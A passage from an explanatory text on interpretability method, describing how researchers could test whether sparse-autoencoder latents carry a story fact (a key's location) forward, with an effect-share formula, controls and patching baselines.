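The lamp is a control for latents that make the word "kitchen" more likely in any sentence. The test in the fourth column is harder to pass by accident. If the model uses the edited state, then carrying the key out of the kitchen must put it in the attic, so an edit towards the kitchen should make "attic" more likely.

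The size of the effect also matters. Let $m$ be the log-odds of "kitchen" over "attic" after "The key is in the". The edit's share of the full effect is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{attic}}}{m_{\text{kitchen}} - m_{\text{attic}}}$$

where $m_{\text{attic}}$ comes from the original story and $m_{\text{kitchen}}$ from a version in which Mia leaves the key in the kitchen. If these are −3 and +3 and the edit gives −1, then $F = 2/6$, or one third. Edits of the same size to random latents, and to topic latents, show how much of that third any disturbance would cause.

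An edit at the last word, as in the monitoring study, tests only whether the direction affects the answer. To test whether the model carries the fact forward, researchers would edit the latent during "She ate in the garden" and leave the later tokens unedited. In a Persistent SAE, they would also have to stop the edited memory from changing later hidden states. Otherwise the SAE would keep reapplying the edit, and researchers could mistake its memory for the model's.

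If the edit fails, the latent may be irrelevant, or the model may have other copies of the fact. Adding back the SAE's error preserves any copy that the dictionary missed. Replacing the whole hidden state at those tokens with the one from the kitchen story gives an upper limit on what editing a latent there could do. If the answer is still "attic", the model is probably retrieving the location from the earlier words, and no latent at the garden tokens could have changed it.

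None of the three studies edits a fact in this way. Lubana and colleagues came closer by using TFA to edit the model's position on a grid of words, but they made the edit at the last token, so the model did not have to carry anything forward.
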